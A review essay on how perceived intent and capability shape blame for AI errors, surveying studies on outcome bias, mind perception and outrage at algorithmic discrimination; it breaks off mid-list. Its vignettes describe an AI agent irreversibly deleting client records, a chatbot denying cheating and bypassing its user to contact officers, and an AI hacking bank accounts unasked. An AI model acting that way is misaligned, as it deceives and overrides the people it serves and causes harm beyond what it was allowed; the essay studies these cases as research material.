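# How Perceived Intent and Capability Shape Blame for AI Errors and Human Oversight

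## How people decide that someone is to blame

Blame is the judgment that an agent is at fault for a bad event. For most of a century, psychologists have studied how people make this judgment, and until recently nearly all the agents in their studies were human. AI systems now do work that people used to do, and some of their errors cause harm. Observers must then assign fault to the system, its user, the company that built it, or the overseer, a person whose job is to watch the system and correct or stop it. Their judgment depends heavily on two beliefs, either of which may be wrong. Perceived intent is the degree to which an observer believes an agent acted on purpose. Perceived capability is how well the observer believes a system can do a task.

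Suppose a small firm asks its office assistant to free up space on a shared drive. The assistant deletes a folder labeled "old", which turns out to hold seven years of client records that the firm hasn't backed up. The assistant is a human employee in one version of the story and an AI agent in the other. An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision.

### Cause, wrongdoing, blame and payment

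People at the firm can ask who caused the loss, who did wrong, who is to blame, and who must pay. These questions can have different answers. For example, a failing disk can cause the same loss with nobody at fault. Everyday English obscures the difference between causing a loss and being at fault, since people also "blame" a cancelled picnic on the rain, as Cushman (2008) notes in *Crime and punishment*.

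Blame differs from a judgment of wrongness because it applies to an agent rather than an act. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, add that blame needs a warrant. Someone can call an act "just wrong" without giving a reason, but a manager who says that an employee deserves blame has to be able to say why, such as that she knew what was in a folder or should have looked.

Payment is a matter of liability, a legal duty to pay or answer for harm, and it can fall on people who did nothing blameworthy. Alicke (2000), in *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame*, gives the example of a food plant manager who follows every safety precaution and is still legally responsible for tainted meat. With the AI agent the mismatch runs the other way. Observers may well blame it, but American tort law does not treat an AI system as a legal person, so it cannot be a defendant or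 compensate anyone, as Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*

Many researchers ask participants about "responsibility", which can mean any of the four. Malle and colleagues drop the word for this reason. They cite one team that defined moral responsibility to participants as being worthy of blame, and another that explained blame as being morally responsible. Two experiments on "responsibility" may therefore have measured different things, so readers need to know the exact question participants were asked to interpret the results.

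### The Path Model of Blame

Malle and colleagues describe blame as a judgment that an observer reaches by working through a series of questions. Each answer determines the next question, and the series splits into two branches at one point.

1. Has something happened that violates a norm?
2. Did an agent cause it? If not, the observer may be angry or sad but has nobody to blame.
3. Did the agent bring it about intentionally? Here the path forks.
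4. If the agent did, what were the reasons? A good reason can remove most of the blame. A selfish or vengeful one adds to it.
5. If the agent did not, did the agent have an obligation to prevent the event, and the capacity to do so? An unintended harm brings blame only if the observer answers yes to both.

To have had the capacity to prevent a harm, an agent must have been mentally able to foresee it and physically able to avert it. Observers consider the questions in order by default, but they skip ahead when they learn several facts at once. For example, someone who hears that a man forgot his wife's birthday can already infer that he did not do it on purpose and that he had a duty to remember.

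Much of the direct evidence for this order comes from the researchers who proposed the model. In one set of experiments, they briefly described bad events and let participants ask for whatever else they wanted to know. Participants mostly asked about causes first, then about intention once they knew that an agent was involved, then about reasons once they knew that the act was intentional. A similar order appeared when participants had only two seconds to accept or refuse a piece of information. In another experiment, participants read sentences such as "Eric broke Monica's arm", which most people take to describe an accident, and then received a further fact. They revised their blame more slowly when the fact was a reason for breaking her arm than when it concerned whether Eric could have prevented it. A reason forced them to go back and reconsider whether the act was intentional. Nguyen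 and colleagues have since tested the model's unintentional branch on mock jurors.

The model applies fairly easily to the human version of the office case. The loss of the records violates a norm, and the employee caused it. She meant to delete the folder but not to lose the records, so the observer takes the unintentional branch. She had an obligation to prevent the loss because looking after files is part of her job, and she had the capacity to prevent it because she could have opened the folder or asked a colleague. The observer therefore gives her some blame, though less than if she had wiped the records to spite her employer. If she had deleted the folder to stop a virus from spreading, her reason might excuse her altogether.

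In the AI version, the difficulty arises at the second question. Under this model, an agent is a candidate for blame only if it caused the event, the norm applies to it, and it can understand and remember norms and adjust its behavior to them. Infants lack this capacity. Observers can disagree about whether an AI agent has it, and those who see only a tool will turn directly to the people who deployed it.

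Intentionality is no easier to judge. Malle and colleagues find five components in the ordinary concept: desire, belief, intention, skill and awareness. The AI agent may leave a log containing a plan to delete the folder, which looks like evidence of belief and intention, but it does not show whether the system wanted anything. The obligation is unclear too. An employee takes on duties with a job, while an AI agent has instructions, and the duty to protect the records may rest with whoever gave it access to the drive. Capacity depends on technical facts that few observers know, such as whether the agent could read the files or stop and ask. Most people will rely on their general impression of what AI can do, which is how perceived capability affects their judgment.

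### When the wish to blame comes first

In the Path Model, the facts lead to the blame. Alicke argues that blame also affects how people see the facts. His culpable control model starts with three links that an observer examines: whether the person acted freely, how much the act contributed to the harm, and whether the person wanted and foresaw the result. The stronger these links are, the more control the person had and the more the observer blames them. This part of the model largely agrees with the Path Model.

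But observers also react immediately and emotionally to the event and the people involved, including to details irrelevant to fault, such as a person's looks or reputation. A negative reaction leads to what Alicke calls blame validation, in which observers exaggerate how much control the person had, accept weaker evidence than they otherwise would, or look for facts that support the blame they already feel. *What Is Blame and Why Do We Love It?* (Alicke, Rogers and Taylor, 2018) describes people as revising their criteria for evidence to fit an initial hypothesis of blame.

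The best-known illustration of how motive affects judgments about causation is a speeding driver who has an accident. Alicke (1992), in *Culpable Causation*, told some participants that the driver was hurrying home to hide a vial of cocaine and others that he wanted to hide an anniversary present for his parents. Participants named the driver as the primary cause of the accident more often when he was hiding cocaine.

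Malle and colleagues reply that participants may have treated the motive as evidence of worse driving, since a man with cocaine to hide could have been driving faster or paying less attention. The study did not measure whether participants thought so. In four studies by Malle and colleagues, participants lowered their blame after hearing an excuse as readily as they raised it after hearing something damning. People determined to blame should not do this. However, *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026), a review of when intentions matter to moral judgment, cites a later experiment in which strong American partisans gave excuses less weight when the wrongdoer belonged to the other side. People do seem to ask the questions in the Path Model, then, but they weigh the answers differently depending on whom they are judging. An observer who already distrusts AI might decide that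 the office agent "must have known" what was in the folder, based on evidence that the same observer would find weak if a colleague were accused.

### What the outcome adds

Suppose a backup of the records turns up the next morning. Most people would now be more forgiving, even though the assistant did the same thing. This is an example of outcome bias, the tendency to judge the same decision more harshly because it happened to turn out badly.

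Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, set out to isolate outcome bias. They recognized that an observer who does not know what the decision maker knew has some reason to suspect a careless decision when the outcome is disastrous. To show a bias, the experimenter therefore has to tell the observer everything relevant that the decision maker knew, including the odds. In one case, a heart condition has forced a 55-year-old man to stop work. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies.

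Twenty students rated the decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable). The average rating was 0.85 after the success and −0.05 after the death. Across all the matched medical cases, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher after a success. Students who were asked in these experiments said that outcomes should not count, but outcomes still affected their ratings. The first sample was tiny, and each student saw both versions of every case, so many remembered and repeated their earlier answer. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the experiment online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. It found an effect of 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, and the effect appeared even among participants who said that outcomes should be ignored.

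The students were rating the quality of a decision, which is not quite the same as blame. Cushman compared several moral judgments in a vignette experiment, in which people judge short written cases that differ in one or a few details. In one story, Jenny is welding metal that her partner is holding. The story has eight versions, which vary whether she wants to burn her partner's hand, whether she believes the heat will reach it, and whether it gets burned. Different groups rated how wrong Jenny's behavior was, how permissible it was, and how much blame or punishment she deserved. The table gives the share of the variation in average ratings that each factor explained.

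| Judgment | Belief | Desire | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Permissibility | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| Blame | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| Punishment | 38% | 30% | 20% |

Cushman explains the pattern by two processes. In one, people start from the act and examine the mental states behind it to judge how wrong it was. In the other, they start from the harm and look for whoever caused it. Judgments of blame and punishment use both. Cushman tested an odd prediction of this idea with a story in which Jenny tries and fails to burn her partner, who then gets burned by picking up another piece of hot metal. Participants blamed Jenny less than when nobody got burned, but their ratings of wrongness hardly changed. On Cushman's account, the injury leads people to look for its cause, and they find that Jenny didn't cause it.

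It is still unclear how much outcomes affect blame in general. A meta-analysis cited by Malle and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.17 between the severity of an outcome and blame, which means severity explained about 3% of the variation in blame. This differs from Cushman's result partly because Cushman averaged over participants before comparing stories, which removes the differences between individuals.

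Researchers also dispute why outcomes affect blame. In another common story, a homeowner shoots a man in his daughter's bedroom who turns out to be either a burglar or her boyfriend. People blame the homeowner more if it was the boyfriend. But in that version the homeowner was also mistaken, and later work suggests that readers blame him more for his unjustified belief than for the death. This objection does not apply to the surgery cases, because both the physician and the raters knew the odds. According to Kupfer and colleagues, part of the outcome's effect comes from observers inferring that the person was careless, and part is direct, especially on judgments about punishment.

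### Seeing a mind

Every theory so far involves observers inferring mental states, and it is easier to take for granted that a person has a mind than that a machine does. Mind perception means seeing an entity as having a mind. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) collected 2,399 online surveys in which people compared pairs of characters from a set of thirteen, which included a baby, a dog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot named Kismet. Each survey asked about one mental capacity, such as feeling pain, or one personal judgment, such as which character the respondent liked more.

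The ratings of eighteen capacities fell into two groups, which the researchers named experience and agency. Experience includes hunger, fear, pain and pleasure, while agency includes self-control, memory, planning and thought. God, for example, scored high on agency and low on experience. Agency in this sense is a perceived mental power, separate from autonomy, which is how far a system chooses its own goals and means.

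The two dimensions were linked to different moral judgments. When respondents chose which of two characters would deserve more punishment for causing a death, their answers correlated much more strongly with agency (0.82) than with experience (0.22). Their answers about which character it would be more painful to harm followed experience instead. The correlations cover only thirteen characters, and agency and punishment were partly linked by definition, because "morality" was one of the capacities that made up agency. Still, the result helps explain why the office agent is hard to judge. Planning and desire are both parts of intention, but this scheme places planning under agency and desire under experience. An observer who thinks the agent can plan but has no feelings therefore credits it with only part of intention.

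### What vignettes can and cannot show

Most of what researchers know about blame for AI errors comes from vignettes, which let them isolate the effect of a single detail. A researcher can write a story about the deleted records, change "a new employee" to "an AI agent", give each version to a random half of the participants and compare their ratings. The better studies also measure each kind of judgment separately. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, described a user and an AI system that both played a part in hacking bank accounts. Participants scored each of them for causing the loss, for blame and for being able to foresee the loss, and judged how likely the loss would have been without each one. In a further experiment, the researchers swapped the roles of the human and the AI.

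However, changing one phrase in a vignette can change much of what readers assume, because they fill gaps in the story. A reader of the AI version may assume that the agent worked in seconds, or that a large company stands behind it. Malle and colleagues think such inferences make bias very hard to prove with vignettes, because a story has no facts beyond its text to check them against. Results also depend on whether participants see one version or more. In one study that Malle and colleagues discuss, a wrongdoer's character affected blame when each participant read about one person, but not when participants read about both a good and a bad person.

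Vignettes are also clearer than real wrongdoing, which Kupfer and colleagues point out is often ambiguous. They expect people outside the laboratory to give mental states even less weight. Rating blame on a seven-point scale also has no consequences for the participant, so the score does not show who would complain, sue or fire anyone. Accusing a colleague or a supplier can harm the accuser, and *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped* links the standards of evidence that communities set for blame to such harm.

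### When a difference in blame is a bias

Blame is biased if an observer judges the same act differently even though nothing relevant to fault has changed. It is also biased if it rests on a false belief about the system, even if the observer reasons soundly from that belief.

People disagree about whether outcomes are relevant to moral judgment. Malle and colleagues note that a strict utilitarian considers consequences the only proper basis for moral judgment, and so would not see counting them as a mistake. One way to avoid this disagreement is to judge people by their own standard. Participants who said that outcomes should not affect their ratings, but then let them do so, were inconsistent whichever moral theory is right.

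An observer can have good or bad reasons for blaming an AI and a person differently. If the firm told the employee never to delete client records and told the AI agent nothing, it is reasonable to blame the employee more. But if an observer excuses the agent because they wrongly believe it could not open the files, the excuse is unfounded. The hardest case is when the employee and the agent had the same instructions, access and chance to ask. Even then, an observer might have grounds to distinguish them, because blame serves partly to change behavior, and a reprimand that would make an employee more careful might have no effect on software.

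## Perceived intent and the weight given to outcomes

People consider both intentions and outcomes when they judge one another. *How Humans Judge Machines* (Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues, 2021) argues that they give outcomes more weight when the actor is a machine: "people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes." If that is right, people will be less lenient toward an AI system that causes an accident than toward a person who causes the same one. The evidence partly supports this, but it also shows that people care about what a machine seems to know or want.

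### Tsunamis and flags

The book reports more than 80 experiments with 5,904 people in the United States, recruited online. Each experiment described an action and attributed it either to a person or to a machine. Between 150 and 200 people read each version and rated, among other things, how harmful, intentional and morally wrong the action was. Each participant judged either people or machines, but not both, so nobody compared the two directly.

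In one scenario, a tsunami is approaching a town of 10,000 people. The politician or algorithm in charge can save half the town for certain, or try to evacuate everyone with a 50% chance of success. The decision maker tries to save everyone, the evacuation fails, and many people die. Participants considered the algorithm's decision more harmful and less morally right than the politician's, although they thought the two decisions were equally intentional. Hidalgo and colleagues suggest that people gave the politician credit for trying to do the right thing but saw the algorithm as a defective system. The results were similar when the disaster was a forest fire or a hurricane.

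In another scenario, a family finds that its cleaner, either a person or a robot, has used an old national flag to clean the bathroom floor and then thrown it away. This time participants judged the human more harshly than the robot and saw much more intention in the human's actions. They were still keener to replace the robot with a person than the person with a robot, so they had not simply come to prefer robots.

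The flag scenario fits a second pattern in the book. Participants tended to rate a human's action as either very intentional or barely intentional, while their ratings of machines clustered in a narrow range. They could therefore excuse a human completely for an accident but seldom did the same for a machine. When a self-driving car swerved to avoid a falling tree and hit a pedestrian, they even rated its action as slightly more intentional than a human driver's.

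People may thus judge a human and a machine differently because they see different amounts of intention in the same act, or because they give the same amount of intention different weight. The principle is about weight, but a difference in the amount of intention people see could alone explain the flag scenario.

### A formula for wrongness

To separate the two, the researchers estimated how strongly ratings of wrongness depended on ratings of harm and intention. The clearest version comes from a later experiment by Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, with 625 valid responses from people in the United Kingdom. Each participant judged nine actions by "Alice", who was a human for 118 of them and a machine for the other 507. The actions included the failed tsunami rescue, the flag, a biased university admissions process and a traffic guard's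 mistake that led to a collision. Participants rated each action on five-point scales for wrongness (W), harm (H) and intention (I). With each scale running from 0 to 1, the researchers fitted this formula:

W = constant + B1·H + B2·I + B3·H·I

B1 is the weight of harm and B2 is the weight of intention. B3 measures any additional wrongness when an action is both harmful and intentional.

| Who acted | Constant | Harm (B1) | Intention (B2) | Harm × intention (B3) |
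|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.161 | 0.204 | 0.372 | 0.226 |
| Machine | 0.199 | 0.334 | 0.216 | 0.158 |

For a serious accident, with harm at 0.8 and intention at 0.1, the formula puts a human's wrongness score at 0.161 + (0.204 × 0.8) + (0.372 × 0.1) + (0.226 × 0.8 × 0.1), or about 0.38. A machine's score is about 0.50. If the harm is the same but the act looks deliberate, with intention at 0.9, wrongness rises to about 0.82 for the human and 0.77 for the machine.

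So people judge the machine more harshly than the human for the accident, but less harshly for the deliberate act. At this level of harm, the two formulas give the same result when intention is about 0.67. The office AI agent that deleted the client records would score well below that on intention, so the formulas imply that people would consider its action more wrong than an employee's.

These are averages, and they describe judgments of humans better than judgments of machines. Harm and intention together explained about 51% of the variation in wrongness ratings for the human Alice, but only 27% for the machine, so the formula must leave out much of what people consider when they judge a machine.

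### Describing the machine differently

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether people judge a machine more like a human when it seems to have more of a mind. They wrote four descriptions of the machine, changing a few words to make it sound high or low in agency and high or low in experience, the two dimensions of mind perception.

The researchers' simplified formula for machines high in agency was W = 0.198 + 0.215H + 0.222I + 0.310HI. For machines low in agency, it was W = 0.198 + 0.38H + 0.222I, so intention added the same amount however harmful the action was. The table applies these formulas to the accident and the deliberate act above.

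| Case | Human | High-agency machine | Low-agency machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident (H = 0.8, I = 0.1) | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Deliberate act (H = 0.8, I = 0.9) | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.70 |

In both cases, the high-agency machine is closer to the human. Across all combinations of harm and intention, the average distance from the human formula was 0.030 for high-agency machines and 0.068 for low-agency ones.

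Describing the machine as able to feel had no reliable effect. One effect appeared in a simple analysis but disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences between individual participants. This agrees with Gray and colleagues' earlier finding that people's views on who deserves punishment follow agency more than the ability to feel. But every scenario was about something Alice did, which may have made agency more relevant. The researchers suggest that particular feelings, such as guilt or remorse, might still matter.

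Zhang and colleagues warn that a company could use such descriptions to deflect criticism. By their formulas, the company would do better to present its machine as a capable planner after an accident and as a mere tool after something that looked deliberate.

### How far the principle holds

In the formula, when harm is 0.8, raising intention from 0.1 to 0.9 adds 0.44 to the wrongness of a human's action and 0.27 to that of a machine's. People therefore gave the machine's intention about 60% of the weight they gave the human's. This does not support Hidalgo's strongest statement of the principle, in Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, that intent is "irrelevant" when people judge machines.

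The book's larger data set, with more than 27,000 individual responses, comes closer to the strong claim. There, the same change in intention adds roughly 0.20 for a human and 0.06 for a machine. But these data raise a problem for the other half of the principle, because harm alone explained more than 40% of the variation in wrongness for humans as well as machines, while intention alone explained 2% at most. Humans differed from machines in that intention made their harmful acts seem much worse. Intention may have explained so little by itself because the book also covers good deeds, such as correcting a biased decision, which look better when done on purpose.

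A more basic weakness is that the researchers did not set the levels of harm and intention. They asked participants to rate both, and changing the actor from a human to a machine changed those ratings. Hidalgo and colleagues acknowledge that treating the ratings as unaffected by the actor is a "heroic assumption". The ratings may also influence one another. Alicke's work on blame suggests that someone who already condemns an act may exaggerate how intentional it was. The weights in the formula therefore show how the ratings are associated, but not how people's judgments would change if they learned that a machine had, or had not, acted on purpose.

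"Harm" in these studies also differs slightly from "outcome". Participants rated how harmful the action was, and the actions ranged from misusing a flag to causing a crash. When Cushman varied only the outcome of a single story, ratings of wrongness barely changed, so much of the large effect of harm in Hidalgo's data probably comes from differences between kinds of action.

The tsunami scenario allows a cleaner comparison, because the researchers also wrote a version in which the evacuation succeeds and one in which the decision maker saves half the town for certain. Participants preferred the politician to the algorithm even when the evacuation succeeded, but judged them about equally on harm and morality when they took the safe option. If people gave outcomes more weight when judging machines, they should have rated the algorithm especially well when it saved everyone. They may instead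 have objected to a machine risking people's lives, whatever the result.

### Whether people think a robot can know

*Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) provides a stronger test by varying the actor's state of mind and the outcome separately. Each of the 513 participants read one of twelve versions of a story about a farming company. Jarvis manages the company's potato fields and uses a new fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting firm, or a robot with artificial intelligence that "can make its own decisions", and either knows about the pollution or does not. Then either a dry season leaves the water badly polluted and many people fall ill, or heavy rain dilutes the fertilizer and nobody falls ill.

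Knowledge had by far the largest effect on judgments of both wrongness and blame, and it mattered for the robot as well as for the employee and the firm. The outcome had only a small effect on judgments of wrongness. Participants rated the action about equally wrong whether Jarvis was a robot, an employee or a firm.

When people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the employee or the firm. They also blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did, the opposite of what one would expect if people judged machines by outcomes. Stuart and Kneer suggest that once there are victims, people want to find a human who can answer for the harm, so they play down the robot's part, but they did not test this explanation. The difference in blame between the robot's two outcomes was barely significant when the robot knew about the pollution and not significant when it did not,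 so the result needs replicating.

The experiment shows that people can give great weight to a machine's state of mind when a story clearly describes it. It does not by itself overturn Hidalgo's principle, because knowing that something will cause harm is different from intending the harm, and because the reversal concerned blame, while Hidalgo's formulas concern wrongness.

Participants might not have meant this literally. People say that a self-driving car "wants" to change lanes because that is an easy way to predict what it will do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this the intentional stance, which means treating a thing as if it had beliefs and desires, whether or not it does. If participants were speaking this way about the robot, they might prefer more careful wording when they had the choice.

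Stuart and Kneer therefore asked how far participants agreed with four statements: that Jarvis knew about the pollution, that Jarvis "knew" in quotation marks, that Jarvis had information about it, and that Jarvis was aware of it. Participants did not favor the more cautious wordings more for the robot than for the employee or the firm. The researchers conclude that people attribute knowledge to robots literally, not just as a figure of speech.

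That conclusion is stronger than the test allows. Participants had read "Jarvis knows this" in the story, so those who agreed that the robot knew were partly repeating what they had read. They also rated each of the four statements separately, so someone who thought of the robot's knowledge as a figure of speech could have agreed with all of them. A better test might describe what the robot detected and did, without saying that it knew anything, and then make participants choose one wording.

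The question about desire is more informative, because the story never said whether Jarvis wanted to pollute the water. Average agreement that the agent wanted to do so was below the midpoint for all three agents, even when the agent knew about the pollution, and did not differ significantly between them. The study therefore doesn't show how people would judge a robot that seemed malicious. Stuart and Kneer cite other research in which people explained a robot's behavior by its beliefs, much as they would a person's, but mentioned its needs and wants less often.

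### Discrimination and the question of motive

What an agent wants matters most at the step in the Path Model where observers consider the agent's reasons for an intentional act. Hiring discrimination is a useful case because a rejected applicant loses the job whether a person or an algorithm rejected her. If people looked only at outcomes, they would object equally to both.

People feel less moral outrage at discrimination by an algorithm than at discrimination by a person, according to eight studies reported in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022). Most of the studies involve a technology company that hires almost no women. An audit finds that the cause is the first stage of hiring, in which either a human resources specialist or a self-learning algorithm gives each applicant one to five stars and systematically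 gives women fewer.

In the main test of outrage, 770 participants (after exclusions) rated how angry, outraged and disgusted they felt about the discrimination. Average outrage was 61 out of 100 for the algorithm and 73 for the human specialist. Participants also rated whether the algorithm or specialist had a prejudiced motive, such as a dislike of women. The algorithm scored 59 and the specialist 75. The difference in outrage was not significant in an initial sample of 240, so the researchers registered a plan to recruit more people. People were also less outraged at algorithms than at humans in five further experiments, including some on race and age.

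The researchers then used a mediation analysis, which checks whether one difference can statistically account for another. Once they took perceived motive into account, the difference in outrage disappeared. Perceived intention also explained some of the difference, but less than motive did. Intention and motive are distinct, since a recruiter who deliberately favors men might do so out of dislike for women or because a manager ordered it.

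A mediation analysis cannot prove that perceived motive causes outrage, so the researchers tried to change the motive people perceived. In one study, they told some participants that the algorithm came from a company known for treating women badly, and others that it came from a company that treated women well. Participants saw more prejudice in the sexist company's algorithm, and their outrage at it averaged 5.83 on a seven-point scale, almost the same as for a human (5.85). Outrage at the other company's algorithm averaged 4.96. The researchers acknowledge that some of the outrage at the sexist company's algorithm may have been anger at the company itself.

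Another study avoided that problem by comparing an algorithm described to participants as "just like a human being" with one described as a tool. Perceived prejudice was higher for the humanlike algorithm (60 against 46), but outrage was 52 in both groups, so making people see more prejudice in an algorithm does not always make them angrier. Seeing a human likeness may also make people more forgiving, which could have canceled out the effect of perceived prejudice.

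Ignorance about AI does not seem to explain the lower outrage. In a sample of 155 workers at Norwegian technology companies, people with average or high self-reported knowledge of AI were less outraged by the algorithm than by the human, while those who reported knowing least reacted to both about equally.

### What a company gains from using an algorithm

Using an algorithm protected the company's reputation less reliably. In one of the studies by Bigman and colleagues, before participants heard about any discrimination, they were more outraged at a company that screened applicants with an algorithm than at one that used a person (24 against 11 out of 100). After they heard about it, outrage rose less at the company with the algorithm but ended up no lower (65 against 60, not a significant difference).

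When participants compared two companies side by side, they were slightly less critical of the one with the discriminating algorithm (54 against 60). They also gave a company less credit when an algorithm had increased the number of women it hired (42 against 51). Hidalgo and colleagues similarly found that participants judged humans more strongly than machines, both for making biased decisions and for correcting them. But the differences can be small. In an interview, City Journal's *Man Judging Machine*, Hidalgo said that people mostly judge biased humans and machines "quite similarly".

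Using an algorithm helped the company most in judgments of liability. Bigman and colleagues told 225 men that rejected applicants were suing under Title VII, the part of the American Civil Rights Act that bans discrimination at work. Participants then rated how liable the company was for intentional discrimination. The average rating was 49 out of 100 when an algorithm had evaluated the applicants and 67 when a person had, and perceived motive again accounted for the difference.

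The participants had good reason to look for a prejudiced mind, because the researchers had told them that the law requires intentional prejudice for this kind of claim. The study did not ask about Title VII claims that do not require intent. Real jurors would also hear evidence about who built the algorithm, what data it was trained on and what managers knew.

### When the algorithm looks more prejudiced

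Other experiments found the opposite. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports four studies with 1,252 people in total. Participants thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who took the same discriminatory action. Bigman worked on both projects, so the disagreement is not simply between rival groups. The conference abstract reporting this result does not describe the scenarios, so it is hard to say why the findings differ.

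The conflict may arise because people judge an algorithm by what they assume about the humans behind it. The study with the sexist software company shows that such assumptions can make an algorithm seem as prejudiced as a person. A scenario that brings to mind a male-dominated technology industry might therefore produce a different result from one that presents the algorithm as a neutral calculator. Nobody has yet shown that this explains the conflict.

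In *People see more of their biases in algorithms*, participants made decisions and then evaluated those of an algorithm trained on their own. They saw more bias in the algorithm's decisions than in their own, even when the decisions were identical. But people may be reluctant to see their own bias, and Bigman and colleagues asked participants about a stranger rather than themselves.

The direction of the effect therefore seems to depend on how participants believe the algorithm came to discriminate. Bigman and colleagues' evidence for reduced outrage is more detailed than the evidence against it, but the contrary studies are reason enough not to treat reduced outrage as a general rule.

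### Language models that seem to explain themselves

The machines in these scenarios mostly drive, clean or score applicants, and the reader has to guess the intent behind their behavior. Language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text that can look like a direct statement of their motives. This text gives observers more evidence of intent, though the added evidence may not be more reliable.

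For *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, Banks (2025) interviewed 28 people who were not AI experts and showed them invented exchanges with ChatGPT. In one, the chatbot wins three coin tosses in a row against a user and denies cheating. In another, it bypasses the user to send a military analysis to senior officers and writes, "My analysis is superior." In a third, it recommends a hotel inside a volcano to someone planning a trip to Hawaii.

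Banks distinguishes between behavior that is bad because the system malfunctions and behavior that is bad because it violates a moral norm. The volcano hotel could be either. People will call it an error if they think the model made a mistake and a lie if they think it meant to deceive. People who write AI incident reports have to make the same choice of words. Across the exchanges, interviewees complained both that the AI had failed to do its job and that it had behaved in a socially unacceptable way.

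Some interviewees also described their AI tools in human terms. One said that Microsoft's Copilot "feels very needy" because it kept appearing where they did not want it. Another recalled a chatbot that "sounded really confident" while giving incomplete instructions for jump-starting a car. These remarks may be literal or figurative, and interviews cannot measure how much they add to blame. However, Banks cites work by Joo (2024) in which seeing a mind in an AI could lead people to morally blame it for what they would otherwise consider a malfunction.

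## Perceived mind and capability

People may blame an AI system more when it seems to have a mind, but they might also blame it more simply because it seems good at its job. There is a straightforward argument for expecting this:

1. People blame an agent for harm it did not intend only if they think it had the capacity to prevent that harm.
2. A more capable system seems to have more of this capacity.
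3. People will therefore blame a more capable system more for unintended harm.

If the firm's AI agent could read only folder names, an observer may conclude that it couldn't have known what "old" contained. If it could open every file, recognize client records and ask before deleting them, the loss looks avoidable. But the conclusion that greater capability brings more blame assumes that blame rises with the capacity to prevent harm, rather than just requiring some minimum of it.

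"Capable" can also mean several things. A system may be skilled at a task, seem to have a human-like mind, or have a human-like appearance or manner, such as a face, a name or a friendly voice. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review of why people see AI as human, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) separate these meanings and point out that someone can think a system competent without thinking it feels anything. Experiments on blame often change two or three of these at once, which makes it hard to tell whether skill had any effect.

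### Whether blame follows the capacity to prevent harm

Car crashes are a good test of the argument because some are much harder to avoid than others. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) used stories in which a human driver or an automated car makes a mistake and crashes. The situations were simple, complex or novel (ones a driver would rarely have met before). In the larger of two experiments, 317 people gave the driver an average of 73 points of blame out of 100 for mistakes in simple situations, 61 in novel ones and 47 in complex ones. Blame fell gradually as crashes became harder to avoid, which is consistent with the argument.

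However, the same participants thought the situations were harder for the automated car than for the human driver, and still blamed the car more. The capacity to prevent a crash helps explain why people blame a driver more in one situation than in another, but not why they blamed the machine more than the human.

Nguyen and colleagues found that capacity also matters when people divide fault among humans and companies. When their mock jurors thought one party met more of the Path Model's two conditions, obligation and capacity, than another, they gave that party at least as much fault as the other in 84% of comparisons. The rate expected by chance was 58%.

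*Moral reasoning in a digital age* (Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2024) examined blame after people had used an AI system themselves. Participants sorted photographs of mushrooms into edible and inedible with the help of an AI app. They then imagined giving a friend a mushroom that the app had wrongly called edible, and the friend becoming ill.

In the first experiment, with 410 people, about half saw visual explanations of the app's decisions, which highlighted the parts of the photograph that had mattered most and showed similar examples. This group blamed the AI slightly less than the rest did (3.72 against 4.15 on a seven-point scale), but did not blame themselves significantly more. The researchers suggested that an explanation gives users a chance to spot the mistake, which makes it harder to use the app as a scapegoat. But when they tested three kinds of explanation separately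 on 501 people, none reliably changed how much participants blamed the AI or themselves. The original effect may have depended on combining two kinds of explanation, or may have been due to chance.

Participants in the second experiment also reported whether they could have recognized the app's mistake. Those who thought so blamed themselves a little more (a correlation of 0.17). This fits the argument, although guilt might also lead people to decide afterward that they should have noticed. Participants were not asked whether the AI could have prevented the error, so the correlation does not show whether the AI's perceived capacity to prevent it affected blame. They blamed the AI more if they considered it responsible for its actions (0.30), but blame had almost no correlation with whether they thought it had a mind of its own (0.01) or could make its own decisions (0.04).

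The participants' written comments are more helpful, because many justified blame by what someone should or could have done. One participant blamed the developers for not checking their app, and another thought the friend should have looked at what he was eating.

### Whether abler systems seem better able to foresee harm

To prevent a harm, an agent has to foresee it. Observers readily believe that an AI can foresee harm. Carro and Lagnado found that when an AI hacked bank accounts to make money for a user who had not asked for anything illegal, participants thought the AI was better able than the user to foresee the losses (68 versus 38 out of 100).

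According to *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* (2026), people generally see more agency in language models such as ChatGPT than in simpler voice assistants such as Alexa, and even more in systems that act more autonomously. They think language models have little ability to feel. Perceived agency seems to increase as systems become more advanced, but these systems differ in autonomy as well as skill.

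The most direct evidence that links an AI's abilities to foresight and blame comes from Kneer and Stuart (2021), in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*. They reused Jarvis, the potato-farming robot from their earlier research, in an experiment with 347 people in the United States. This time, Jarvis is aware of a 20% chance that the fertilizer will pollute the groundwater and uses it anyway. As before, people fall ill in only some versions. The researchers also wrote three versions of the robot:

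- The unsophisticated Jarvis has concepts such as "potato", "dollar" and "yield", but not "pollution" or "human health". It can interact with people only in limited ways.
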